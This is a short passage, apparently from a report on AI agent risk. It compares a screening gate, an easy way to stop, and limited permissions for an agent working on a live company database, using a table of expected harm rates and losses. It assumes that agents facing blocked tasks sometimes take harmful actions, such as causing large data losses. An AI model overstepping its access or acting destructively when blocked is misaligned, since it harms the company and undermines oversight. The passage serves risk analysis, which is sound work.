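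The table compares the three measures for the company with the live database, assuming that the gate refuses 74% of blocked tasks, that giving the agent an easy way to stop cuts the harm rate on those tasks to a sixth, and that working on a copy of the database cuts the largest loss from $500,000 to $5,000.

| Measure | Expected harm rate | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | $5.45 |
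| Screening | 0.52% | $1.60 |
| Easy way to stop | 0.51% | $1.11 |
| Limited permissions | 0.60% | $0.50 |
| All three | 0.50% | $0.26 |

Limiting permissions reduces the expected loss most, but it leaves the harm rate unchanged or even raises it, because taking away access can turn ordinary tasks into blocked ones. If the new limits raised the share of blocked tasks with limited access from 1% to 2%, the expected harm rate would rise from 0.60% to 0.69%, while the expected loss would still fall from $5.45 to $0.69.
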